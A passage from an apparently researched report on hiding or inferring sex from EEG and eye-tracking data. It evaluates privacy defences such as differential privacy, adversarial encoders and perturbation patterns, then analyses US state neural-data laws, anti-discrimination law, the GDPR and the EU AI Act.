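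Eleven people tried the layer in a game in which they shot targets by looking at them. Average scores fell by 3.2% at the weakest setting (ε = 3 and a half-second window) and by 12.0% at the strongest (ε = 0.5, a two-second window and a larger radius). In recordings from 11 other people watching virtual-reality videos, classifiers using raw gaze could identify the viewers, and tell whether they wore contact lenses, almost perfectly. With the layer on, classifiers trained on noisy gaze did little better than guessing. Li and colleagues did not test whether the layer hides sex.

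The formal protection is much weaker over a whole session. If two gaze paths differ across m windows, the guarantee weakens from ε to mε. Ten minutes at the strongest setting contains 300 windows, so mε can reach 150, which places no practical limit on inferring a preference that persists throughout the session. The guarantee also does not cover timing, such as how long a fixation lasts, and the layer does not yet cover blinks or pupil size.

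### Training an encoder to remove sex

Random noise affects useful and private information alike. Adversarial training tries to remove particular attributes while keeping what a chosen task needs. NeuroPriv does this as follows:

1. It starts with 17 EEG features for each stretch of signal and adds the product of every pair, giving 153 numbers.
2. A network called the encoder compresses these into an embedding.
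3. A second network uses the embedding to predict whether the person was resting or doing mental arithmetic, which is the useful task. Three more networks, the adversaries, try to infer sex, age group and identity from it.
4. Training improves all four predictors. But it adjusts the encoder to help only the task network, and to make the adversaries' errors larger.
5. After training, the developer discards the adversaries, and the device sends only the embedding.

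If L is the size of each network's errors and λ sets how much each attribute matters, the encoder tries to minimise

L(task) − λ₁L(sex) − λ₂L(age) − λ₃L(identity)

An encoder might defeat its own adversaries by moving information about sex to a form they cannot use but another classifier can. Gomasta and colleagues therefore trained new classifiers of three types on the finished embeddings and reported the best balanced accuracy for each target:

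| Target | Guessing | Original features | NeuroPriv embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful task | 0.500 | 0.788 | 0.781 |
| Sex | 0.500 | 0.858 | 0.563 |
| Age group | 0.333 | 0.789 | 0.467 |
| Identity | 0.028 | 0.692 | 0.206 |

They also tried adding random noise to the features, and masking the eight most revealing features by setting each to its average. These tests used the other partition of the data, so the defences are most fairly compared by how much of the above-chance accuracy each removed. For sex, noise removed about 30% and masking 14%, compared with 82% for NeuroPriv. Masking may have done poorly because the attributes show up in different features. Sex was most closely associated with theta power, age with relative beta power and identity with absolute beta power.

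Accuracy in inferring age rose slightly under both simpler defences. Neither defence can add information about age, so the rise probably reflects chance variation among only 36 people.

NeuroPriv passes the test of retrained attackers, but it may not have hidden sex in the way the table suggests. As the scores before the defence hinted, the same people may have appeared in the training and test data. With identity accuracy down to 0.206, the lookup calculation used earlier predicts an accuracy for sex of

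0.206 + 0.794 × 0.486 ≈ 0.59

and about 0.46 for age group. The observed scores were 0.563 and 0.467. NeuroPriv could have produced nearly all of this improvement simply by making 36 known people harder to recognise. Whether it would hide the sex of a stranger remains untested.

Adversarial training also protects only the attributes the developer thought to include. An embedding that hides sex, age and identity may still reveal an illness. Adding an adversary for illness requires training data from people whose diagnoses the developer knows.

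### Adding patterns to the EEG

Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, altered recordings in a way that leaves them looking almost unchanged. For each label, such as "female", they calculated a tiny pattern that made a classifier more confident in that label, then added it to every recording from someone with that label. A model trained on the altered recordings learns the added patterns, which are easier to detect than any natural difference, and fails on recordings without them.

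The team used 62-channel EEG from 54 people who each attended two sessions, training on one session and testing on the other. They protected identity, sex and BCI experience, meaning whether someone had used a brain-computer interface before. Balanced accuracies for three types of network were as follows:

| Attribute | Guessing | Trained on original EEG | Trained on altered EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
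| Identity | 1.9% | 26–49% | 3–10% |
| Sex | 50% | 78–82% | 50–51% |
| BCI experience | 50% | 67–72% | 50–51% |

Accuracy on the useful tasks, such as detecting which hand someone imagined moving, fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average.

This defence addresses a narrow threat, in which someone trains a sex classifier on the published dataset and then uses it on ordinary recordings. The test recordings presumably lacked the added patterns, because a model that had learned them would otherwise have scored very highly. All 54 people contributed to both the training and the test data, so the experiment does not show how well the defence works when the classifier is used on new people.

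An attacker could instead train a classifier on unaltered EEG from elsewhere and apply it to the protected recordings. Meng and colleagues do not report testing this, and their method might help such an attacker, since each pattern makes a classifier more confident in the correct label. Every woman's recording carries the same faint "female" pattern, so anyone who discovered the pattern could use it to identify women's recordings. The method also requires knowing each person's sex in advance, so a headset could not use it for a wearer who declined to state theirs.

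### Foundation-model embeddings

Embeddings from a general-purpose model may not be safe to share, even if they are hard to turn back into voltages. In a June 2026 audit, Tai tested several ways of protecting embeddings produced by BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT. None reduced a leak by the required amount while keeping a useful task accurate.

The audit measured how well an attacker could infer spectral features (the strength of different frequencies) or sleep stage, but not sex. A defence could fail the audit and still hide sex, for instance by removing differences between the sexes while keeping each person's changes from waking to sleep.

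When the attacker had other recordings of the same people, strong random noise cut the share of segments linked to the right person to between 17% and 26%. Guessing among 20 people would be right 5% of the time. The score for recovering spectral features from BIOT's embeddings fell from 0.84 to 0.35, where zero means no better than meaningless embeddings. With the same noise, the other two models scored 0.31 and 0.22.

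An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can partly compensate by giving less weight to the numbers with the most noise relative to signal. Under the strongest noise, such an attacker distinguished sleep from waking in people absent from the training data with a balanced accuracy of 0.817, compared with 0.799 for an attacker without that knowledge and 0.907 when no noise was added.

Shrinking the embeddings to 16 numbers still let the attacker link 77% of segments to the right person, and randomly deleting parts of the embeddings still let the attacker link 67%. Using a different model may not help much either. A decoder built for one of the three models recovered spectral features from the other two after a simple linear conversion, even for people it had not been trained on. To work out the conversion, the attacker needs embeddings of the same EEG segments from both models.

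Part of the negative result was unavoidable. In the test that added differential privacy to training, inferring sleep stage was both the leak and the useful task, so no defence could have reduced the leak without making the data less useful. The spectral features pose a similar problem because many uses of EEG depend on them.

### When the useful result depends on sex

Mental arithmetic and reading a comic are convenient test tasks because they have little to do with sex. But many medical conditions are more common in one sex, so even a perfect diagnosis reveals something about a patient's sex.

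Suppose a headset correctly diagnosed everyone in the depression dataset discussed earlier, where 34 of the 46 depressed people and 40 of the 75 healthy people were women, and sent only the word "depressed" or "healthy". A recipient who guessed "female" for the depressed and "male" for the healthy would be right about 34 of the 74 women and 35 of the 47 men, a balanced accuracy of

(34/74 + 35/47) / 2 ≈ 0.60

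No encoder could bring this down to 0.50 without making the diagnoses worse. To make the diagnosis uninformative about sex, the headset would have to diagnose depression in equal shares of women and men, but the true shares are 46% and 26%. It could equalise the diagnosed shares by missing about 15 of the depressed women, by wrongly diagnosing about 10 healthy men, or by some of both.

Adversarial training with a large enough λ for sex would push an encoder towards such errors. A developer could avoid this by training the encoder to hide sex only among people with the same diagnosis. The recipient would then learn whatever the diagnosis implies about a patient's sex, but ideally nothing more.

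## US neural-data laws and inferred sex

Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have each passed a law regulating how companies use neural data, which is information obtained by measuring the nervous system. None of these laws forbids a company from inferring a wearer's sex from EEG. At most, they require the company to ask the wearer's permission first, or to stop if the wearer objects. They largely do not cover inferring sex from eye-tracking data.

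### Federal law

HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, covers healthcare providers, health insurers and companies that handle data for them. Davis Wright Tremaine explain that it does not apply to a manufacturer that sells headsets directly to consumers if no such organisation handles the data. HIPAA may therefore protect an EEG recording made in a clinic but not the same kind of recording made at home.

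The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promised to use EEG only for meditation scores and then inferred its users' sex, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception. The case would be harder if the company had made no promise, because the FTC would have to show that the inference was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Storing the inferred sex without using it might not meet that test.

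The FTC Act does not require companies to publish a privacy policy or let people see and delete their data. In the Neurorights Foundation's 2024 survey, 73% of consumer neurotechnology companies had a policy that covered their products, so about a quarter had no such policy for the FTC to enforce. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers apps that track sleep or mental health. It requires companies to tell people about a breach, but does not limit what they infer.

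The proposed federal MIND Act would direct the FTC to study neural data and provide a standard definition of it. The bill had not advanced by May 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine did not expect it to advance in an election year. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The four state laws

Each of the four states added neural data to an existing privacy law, so the laws differ in the duties they impose as well as in how they define neural data. The table draws on the statutes and on *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025).

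| State | Nervous system covered | Main duty | In force since | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Central and peripheral | Get consent first | August 2024 | Attorney general |
| California | Central and peripheral | Limit use if the consumer asks | January 2025 | Attorney general and privacy agency |
| Montana | Central and peripheral | Get express consent, separately for some uses | October 2025 | Attorney general |
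| Connecticut | Central only | Get consent first, and process only what is reasonably necessary | July 2026 | Attorney general |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is all the other nerves. EEG measures brain activity, so EEG data fits all four definitions. Each state's law also has a detail that could determine whether the law applies to someone who infers sex.

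It is unclear whether Colorado's law covers neural data that isn't used for identification. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) added "biological data" to the sensitive data that companies need consent to process. It defines biological data as information about a person's body or nervous system that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification. This definition "includes neural data", but the bill's separate definition of neural data doesn't mention identification.

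*The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) concludes that the identification condition applies to neural data too. Colorado's law would then cover little neural data, because companies rarely use it to identify people. A headset that inferred its wearer's sex without identifying them would not be covered. *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058*, by the law firm Hunton, points out that the definition of neural data has no such condition. The act's opening declaration supports this broader reading, since it lists biological data and neural data as separate additions and attaches the condition only to biological data. But the declaration is not the operative definition, and a court could decide either way.

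The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1223* (2024) made neural data a type of sensitive personal information. The act covers information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, provided it is "not inferred from nonneural information". According to Victory, California treats sensitive information like any other personal information unless a business uses it to infer characteristics about a consumer. Inferring sex meets that condition.

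However, this protection applies only once consumers opt out by telling the business to use their sensitive information only as needed for the service an average customer would expect. A wearer could probably use this right to stop a meditation app from inferring sex for advertising, but not from computing a calm score. The law also applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $25 million or trade in the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households, so many small app developers are exempt.

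Montana has the most detailed consent rules. Under the Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025), a company needs express consent to collect neurotechnology data, and separate consent to give it to a third party or use it beyond the product's primary purpose. It also needs express consent to sell the data or base marketing on it. The company may not disclose the data to the consumer's employer, or to a health, life or long-term care insurer, unless the consumer expressly agrees. Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025) reports that the bill became law without the governor's signature.

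These duties may apply to hardly any headset makers. Montana added the new rules to its genetic privacy act, which binds only an "entity", still defined as an organisation that sells consumer genetic tests or that collects, uses or analyses genetic data. Victory suggests that legislators may have kept this definition by accident. Mathews reads the law as applying to anyone who handles Montanans' neural data. That was probably the aim, but the narrower reading fits the text better.

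Connecticut's law has fewer gaps for EEG. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill No. 1295* (2025) covers "any information" from measuring the central nervous system, whatever the company uses it for. It applies to businesses of any size that process sensitive data. But it exempts insurers, many banks, non-profit organisations and data about employees, so it doesn't restrain some of the organisations best placed to use an inferred attribute to harm someone.

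None of the four laws lists sex as sensitive. They regulate the EEG from which a company infers sex, but it is less clear whether they regulate the label "female" once the company has stored it separately. Montana's definition extends to "data associated with neural activity", which could include such a label. Connecticut's list of sensitive data adds "or information derived therefrom" after genetic and biometric data but not after neural data. A company could argue that legislators deliberately left out labels derived from neural data, but a regulator could reply that a label computed from EEG is still information generated by measuring the brain.

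### Five hard cases

The table below applies the four laws to five products or datasets. It assumes that the company is large enough for California's law to apply and, except in the last case, that the data are linked to a customer's account. The answers are interpretations of the statutes, since no court decision settles these questions.

| Case | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
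| EEG headband app infers sex | Consent, unless the identification condition applies | Allowed until the wearer objects | Consent, if the company is an "entity" | Consent |
| Virtual-reality headset infers sex from gaze | Probably not neural data | Ordinary personal information | Excluded | Ordinary personal data |
| Muscle-sensing wristband infers sex | Probably as for the headband | Unclear | Probably excluded | Ordinary personal data |
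| Stored EEG embedding | Probably as for the headband | Probably as for the headband | Probably as for the headband | Probably as for the headband |
| De-identified EEG dataset sold to a broker | Exempt if truly de-identified | Exempt if truly de-identified | No explicit exemption | Exempt if truly de-identified |

#### Gaze

Montana's act excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity and gives pupil dilation and motor activity as examples. Eye movements are motor activity, so the act excludes both main kinds of gaze data. California's statute has no such list, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223* (2024), an analysis written before the bill passed, gives the same examples. The committee reasoned that all human behaviour results from the nervous system, so without an exclusion almost any measurement of a person could count as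 neural data.

Colorado has no such exclusion. Nerves control the eye muscles, so someone could argue that an eye tracker measures the peripheral nervous system, but this argument seems weak because an eye tracker films the eye and does not record nerve signals. When California considered wording modelled on Colorado's, industry groups warned that it might cover car systems that monitor drivers' eyes for signs of fatigue.

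Privacy law in California and Connecticut still applies to gaze data. California treats a person's sex as personal information, which a business may collect and use only as reasonably necessary and proportionate for its purposes. Both states apply stricter rules if an app infers sexual orientation, which they treat as sensitive whatever data it comes from. Connecticut also treats data revealing that someone is transgender or non-binary as sensitive. An app that compared inferred sex with stated gender to look for transgender users would therefore need consent there, even if it inferred sex from gaze alone.

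#### Muscle signals

An electromyography (EMG) wristband records the electrical activity of muscles as nerves activate them. Meta sells one that lets people control a device with small finger movements, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that it detects the intention to move before any movement is visible. No study discussed here has tested whether such a wristband reveals sex, but the legal question is the same for any inference.

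Connecticut's definition excludes the band's data because the signal comes from outside the brain and spinal cord. In California, coverage depends on whether EMG measures the nerve's activity or its physical effect. The committee counted electrical signs of neurons' activity as neural and motor activity as non-neural, and EMG has features of both. Montana explicitly excludes motor activity, so its law is less likely to cover EMG. Mathews advises companies to include EMG when they list the neural data they hold, which is the cautious choice.

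#### Embeddings

None of the four laws mentions embeddings. California's comes closest, providing that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files and AI systems that can output personal information. An embedding attached to a customer's account would probably qualify. Colorado's definition of biological data covers data from "processing" or "analysis", and Montana's and Connecticut's definitions are broad enough to cover an embedding computed from EEG. A company that deletes the voltages but keeps the embeddings may therefore still have duties under these laws.

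#### De-identified data

De-identifying data under these laws takes more than deleting names. In California and Connecticut, data is de-identified only if the company holding it cannot reasonably use it to infer information about a particular or identifiable person, or link it to that person. The company must also take reasonable measures to keep the data unlinked, publicly commit not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract. Colorado's privacy act has a similar exemption.

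A recording can pass Connecticut's test, despite the phrase "infer information about", if a buyer can tell that it probably came from a woman but has no way to find out which woman. The test concerns an "identified or identifiable" person, which the law defines as someone who can be "readily identified". California's wording, "a particular consumer", is slightly more open to argument.

The required contracts forbid re-identification, but they don't have to forbid sex inference. A broker could label every nameless recording "female" or "male", or sell the dataset to a buyer who trains a sex classifier on it and then applies the classifier to named customers. The laws might require consent from those customers, but they would not require it from the people whose recordings trained the classifier.

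Whether EEG can be de-identified at all is also debatable. Colorado's legislature found that neural data "always contains sensitive information" that may link it to an individual. The evidence is less absolute, because recordings become harder to match over time and across devices, but a seller who ignores the risk of matching may not meet the legal test for de-identification. Montana's act does not explicitly exempt de-identified brain data, so a seller that qualified as an entity under the act might need express consent even for recordings without names.

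Connecticut's newer rules for data brokers have a similar gap. Brokers must register with the state from January 2027 and, from October 2028, act on deletion requests that consumers submit through a central system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time’s the Charm* (2026). But under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill No. 4* (2026), a seller counts as a broker mainly when its data include identifiers, such as names, or other information that would identify the consumer with reasonable certainty. A company that sells only properly de-identified EEG would therefore not be a broker.

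### New bills and enforcement in 2026

Legislators in six states introduced nine neural-data bills in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Cooley (2026). Vermont's HB 814 became law, but apparently in a much weaker form. The original bill would have required written consent before anyone recorded neural data through a brain-computer interface, and would have let individuals sue. Davis Wright Tremaine report that the signed act recognises six rights, including "nondiscrimination in the development and application of neurotechnologies", but has no enforcement mechanism and does not explain how people can use those rights.

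The Illinois and New York bills were still proposals in March 2026, when Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) reviewed them, and the later legal reviews discussed here do not report that any of them passed. They would affect inferred sex in different ways:

- Illinois SB 2994 would stop employers from using neurotechnology data in employment decisions and restrict its use by health insurers. Like Montana's law, it builds on a genetic privacy act, but it defines "entity" to include companies that sell neurotechnology. People could sue for at least $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one.
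- Illinois HB 5179 would make companies disclose whether a device collects more data than its described function requires. But it covers only devices capable of modifying the nervous system's response, so a headband that merely records EEG might be exempt.
- New York AB 10008 and SB 9008 are matching budget bills. One part would require data brokers to register and to delete people's data on request, including neural data. Legislators can drop parts of a budget bill before passing it, so the adoption of a budget would not by itself show that these rules became law.

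A Virginia bill to classify neural data as biometric data stalled in a subcommittee in February. California's AB 1883, which was pending in March, would ban employers from using surveillance tools that collect neural data. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it would also restrict the use of such tools to infer protected characteristics.

None of the legal reviews discussed here mentions a regulator enforcing the neural-data provisions of the four state laws. Connecticut's provisions had been in force for only five months by December 2026. Private lawsuits are unlikely to make up for any lack of enforcement by regulators, because the only private right to sue that Mathews lists is California's, which covers only data breaches.

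### What consent can and cannot prevent

Suppose someone buys an EEG headband and agrees to let the company analyse their sleep. The company later trains a model that infers sex from the stored recordings. In Connecticut, the earlier agreement would probably not cover this new use. Consent must be specific and informed, and accepting general terms of use does not count. A company also needs fresh consent for a material new purpose unless that purpose is reasonably necessary to, or compatible with, the purposes it disclosed. The consumer's reasonable expectations are one factor in deciding this.

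Such rules can stop a law-abiding company from hiding an inference in a long contract. They also let people change their minds. Connecticut requires companies to stop processing within 15 days after someone withdraws consent, and Colorado requires them to renew consent every 24 months, according to Mathews.

Consent protects people less well from inferences they cannot anticipate. Colorado's legislature found that users cannot choose which neural information to disclose and are unlikely to understand how much others can decode from it, now or later. Someone who agrees to share "brain activity for product improvement" may not realise that this activity can reveal their sex. A depression model that has learned to use sex as a shortcut does not output a sex label, so its developer may also be unaware of the inference and leave it out of the consent form.

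California's opt-out depends even more on what the user knows, because people rarely object to an inference they have never heard of. The California Attorney General (2022) concluded that consumers have a right to know the inferences a business has generated about them, unless the business can show that a legal exception applies. Connecticut's law also gives access to inferences, except where this would reveal a trade secret. But the consumer has to ask, and a company that infers sex for a single decision without storing the result may have nothing to disclose.

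Consent also protects only the person who gives or refuses it, not others who share the headband. Refusing consent does not stop a company from training a sex classifier on other users' recordings.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes an alternative in which companies would owe users duties of loyalty and care, as lawyers and trustees do. A company could then be at fault for an inference that harmed a user, even if the user had agreed to the inference. This would make the company responsible for understanding the data, which it knows more about than the user does. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that these duties would conflict with companies' duties to shareholders. Others think the idea is too vague to apply.

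### Jobs, credit and housing

US anti-discrimination law restricts decisions, generally regardless of how the decision-maker learned someone's sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 workers from treating people worse because of sex. An employer that rejected applicants because they were women would violate it whether it learned their sex from an application form or an EEG classifier. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that firing someone for being gay or transgender is also sex discrimination.

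The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Its regulations generally prevent them from asking an applicant's sex, except for purposes such as monitoring mortgage lending for discrimination. A lender that inferred sex might argue that it had not asked, but it still could not use the inference against the applicant. The Fair Housing Act bans sex discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes, and in housing advertisements.

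These laws usually do not restrict the inference itself. An employer that stores an inferred sex but never uses it may not have discriminated against anyone. If the employer does use it, that can be difficult for a rejected applicant to prove, because the applicant sees only the rejection. Davis Wright Tremaine found no major neurotechnology provider whose terms explicitly prohibit using a device's output in employment or insurance decisions, so an employer might obtain such data without breaking the provider's terms.

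A disparate-impact claim can also challenge a practice that unintentionally disadvantages one sex, which would fit a model that infers sex even though no one designed it to. Congress wrote this type of claim into Title VII in 1991. However, a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and the states.

Wrong labels could also weaken discrimination claims, because courts have disagreed about whether Title VII covers discrimination based on a mistaken belief about someone's protected characteristic. If an employer rejected a man because a classifier labelled him female, his claim could be weaker than that of a woman rejected for the same reason.

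Some state privacy laws support these rules. Connecticut forbids companies from processing personal data in violation of anti-discrimination law, and evidence that a company did or did not test for bias can count in a case under state law. Companies must also assess the risks before they process sensitive data. In California, businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions must meet new requirements from January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

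Protection is weaker for everyday purchases. The federal law on equal access to places such as hotels and restaurants does not prohibit sex discrimination, and no general federal law stops a shop from charging women more. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill banning "surveillance pricing", in which retailers set customised prices using personal data collected through technology such as sensors. The ban would cover prices based on inferred sex, with exceptions for some discounts. When the Future of Privacy Forum described the bill, it was awaiting the governor's signature and was due to take effect in February 2027.

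### Should brain data have its own rules?

Supporters of neural-specific laws argue that brain data differ from most other personal data because people cannot control what the data reveal. Someone can leave a question blank or avoid a topic in a message, but cannot remove the signs of sex from their EEG. A recording may also contain information that nobody can decode yet, so a law passed only after harm is proven could come too late to protect data already collected.

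Naming neural data in the law also removes much of the doubt about whether such data counts as personal information. Oakland Privacy, a group that supported California's bill, noted that experts disagreed on this question and that some companies' policies did not mention neural data. A headband maker knows that it records EEG, even if it does not know everything a model could infer from the recordings.

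Critics reply that the laws draw the boundary in the wrong place. Victory argues that heart rate, breathing and speech can reveal as much about someone's emotions as a brain recording, and that treating the brain as unique exaggerates what neurotechnology can do. Mathews similarly argues that the laws leave out sensitive inferences from eye movements but cover nerve signals that a company uses for something harmless. She expects future laws to focus more on worrying uses of data about thoughts and feelings.

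Inferred sex illustrates the critics' point. In the virtual-reality tests described earlier, headset and controller movements often revealed sex better than gaze did, and a name usually reveals it better than either. Someone charged more because of their inferred sex loses the same amount whichever source the seller used. A law that regulates only EEG would leave the seller free to switch to an easier source.

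But if the law required consent for every inference, people would click through many of the requests without reading them, because software guesses sex from names even for trivial purposes, such as choosing a form of address. Regulators can check whether a headset uploads raw EEG, but they would struggle to detect inferences made on a company's servers.

Legislators could combine the two approaches. Rules on collection and storage could apply only to raw neural recordings, because their future uses are hard to predict, and could require companies to delete the signal once they have computed the score the wearer wanted. Rules on use could apply to sex inferred from any source, as anti-discrimination law already does for jobs, credit and housing. Connecticut's law already combines elements of both, since it protects brain data because of its source and information about sexual orientation or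 transgender status because of what it reveals. Adding inferred sex to the second group would protect sex inferred from gaze data, but legislators would need an exception for ordinary uses of sex that people expect.

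## European and international rules on inferred attributes

No European Union law forbids a company from inferring a wearer's sex from EEG or gaze data, but several laws limit how it may make the inference and use the result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies whether or not a signal counts as neural data, a question disputed in the United States. The AI Act regulates software that uses data about people's bodies to sort them or infer their emotions. Equal-treatment law limits charging women and men different prices.

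### When a recording is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This covers an EEG or eye-tracking recording linked to a customer's account, even though the regulation doesn't mention either technology. It also covers the label "female" that a model computes from the recording, even if the label is wrong.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, meaning data that cannot be linked to a person by any means someone is reasonably likely to use. A court or regulator judging what is reasonably likely considers the cost, the time needed and the available technology. Anonymous data can later become identifiable, for instance if a headset maker sells named recordings that match an older file without names.

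Whether pseudonymised data counts as personal data may also depend on who holds it. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and sent some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the auditing firm Deloitte. According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because pseudonymisation may, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned. The agency still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them at the time of collection. The case concerned the data-protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal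 data in the same way as the GDPR.

Suppose a headband maker sends coded EEG recordings to a research firm that has no realistic way to identify the wearers. The recordings may then be anonymous to the firm, in which case the GDPR would not stop it from labelling each one "female" or "male". The maker would still have to tell wearers that it shares their data. If the firm returned the labels and the maker matched them to customer accounts, the labels would be personal data.

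In November 2025, as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data-protection board and the data-protection supervisor for its institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

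The Council, which represents national governments, dropped the new test from its compromise text of 21 May, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the AI part of the package became law in July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Sex is not a special category

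Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data. These are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade-union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex, age and gender identity are not on the list.

The same recording can therefore fall under different rules depending on its use:

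| Use of the recording | Special category? |
|---|---|
| Logging in with EEG or eye movements | Yes, as biometric data used for identification |
| Screening for depression | Yes, as health data |
| Inferring sexual orientation from gaze | Yes |
| Inferring sex | Not by itself |
| Computing a calm or focus score | Unclear, because it may say something about mental health |

Under the GDPR, a company may process special-category data only if an exception applies, usually explicit consent in the case of a consumer app. Sex is not special-category data, so a company needs only one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds to infer it. One of these, legitimate interests, does not require consent, but the company's interests must outweigh the user's.

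A January 2025 ruling by the EU Court of Justice suggests that a company would find it difficult to justify inferring customers' sex to personalise advertising. The French rail company SNCF Connect required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets online. In case C-394/23, the Court held that this was not necessary to sell a ticket, even if the company wanted to personalise its messages. The company could not rely on legitimate interests if it had not told customers what those interests were, or if the risk of discrimination based on gender identity outweighed them. A meditation app that secretly inferred sex for advertising would have a weaker case than SNCF Connect, which asked customers directly.

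A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires consent to read information from a user's device unless doing so is strictly necessary to provide a service the user requested. An app might therefore need consent to upload EEG for sex inference, even if the GDPR did not require consent. The Commission proposed moving the cookie-consent rules out of this directive, but the Council's May text deleted that change too.

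### Sensitive data that follows from ordinary data

Information that isn't sensitive in itself can reveal sensitive information. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of a declarant's spouse or partner amounts to processing special-category data, because readers can deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. The case concerned the head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania who refused to submit a declaration of private interests. The ethics commission would have published part of the declaration online, including the partner's name.

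Later rulings extended this approach. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court held that Article 9 applies regardless of whether the sensitive information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, the Court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

The Court has not decided when raw brain signals count as health data under Article 9. These rulings could support an argument that all EEG does, since a recording may contain signs of epilepsy or depression. But the inference is harder than in those cases, where anyone could draw a conclusion from a partner's name or a medicine order. Finding illness in a meditation recording takes a trained model and may not work. If a remote possibility of inference were enough, Article 9 would cover nearly all data about people.

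An inferred sex could also become sensitive when combined with other data. If a company knows the sex of a customer's partner and infers the customer's own, it can deduce sexual orientation much as the Lithuanian website's readers could. The law is less clear when a company compares inferred sex with stated gender to look for transgender users. Records of hormone treatment are health data, but a guess that someone is transgender does not clearly fall into any category on the list.

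A mislabelled user can ask the company for a copy of the label and have it corrected. In March 2025, the Court confirmed that the right to correction covers gender identity, in a case about a transgender man whom Hungary's asylum register listed as female. The authorities could ask for reasonable evidence but could not require proof of surgery.

### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR. The data must relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, but need not make unique identification possible. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists EEG and eye tracking as examples. The data must still be personal, so the Act's biometric rules do not cover truly anonymous recordings.

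| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on biometric categorisation | Inferring an individual's race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions | Workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform | Other biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
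| High-risk rules | Emotion recognition outside the ban, and some biometric categorisation | 2 December 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2027. The only bans it added concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Companies that sell high-risk systems before December 2027 need to follow the high-risk rules only if they significantly change the design afterwards, although stricter rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. A mood-tracking headset launched in mid-2027 could therefore remain exempt from these rules for years.

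The categorisation ban has no exception for consent, so an app that worked out users' sexual orientation from how long they looked at pictures of women and men would break it even if every user had agreed. The ban does have an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, according to the legal text reproduced in *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*. Breaking either ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

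The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

### An app that infers sex from EEG

The categorisation ban does not apply to this app, because sex is not one of the listed attributes. "Sex life" is listed, but it refers to sexual behaviour, not to being female or male.

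Whether the app is high-risk is more debatable. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes", and sex is a protected attribute in equality law. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limits this to attributes protected under Article 9 of the GDPR, which does not list sex, and one of the Act's recitals supports that reading. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that assigning an age or gender to a customer for personalised advertising would therefore not be high-risk.

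How the company uses the label can still make a system high-risk. The Act lists recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as separate high-risk uses.

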